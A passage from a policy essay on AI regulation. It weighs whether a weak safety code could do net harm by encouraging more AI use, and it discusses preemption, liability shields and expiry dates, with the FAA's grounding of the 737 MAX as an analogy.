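Opponents of codifying a method fear false assurance, which could increase the use of AI enough to outweigh a code's benefit. Suppose a code cuts the risk from each use by a fraction *r*, but the reassurance multiplies use by *m*. Total risk changes by a factor of *m*(1 − *r*), so the code does net harm if *m* is greater than 1/(1 − *r*). A code that halved the risk would do net harm only if use more than doubled. If it cut risk by only 9.4%, the same percentage by which California's inspections cut injuries, about 10% more use would cancel the benefit.

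The usual reply is that companies already release models quickly without a certificate, so a weak code would add little reassurance. A weak code could also produce the evidence for a stronger one, and Singer and colleagues defend California's SB 53 on this ground. And a regulator with a flawed process may still have useful powers. The FAA had misunderstood MCAS, but it could ground every 737 MAX in the country, and did so three days after the second crash. However, it had let them fly for nearly five months after the first crash, and some AI failures might leave no chance to learn from a first disaster.

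The reply is convincing unless the weak code replaces existing protections, for example by overriding stricter state laws or shielding compliant companies from lawsuits. Legislators could avoid most of the danger by denying these legal effects to any code that had not passed the six tests, and by setting an expiry date even for one that had.
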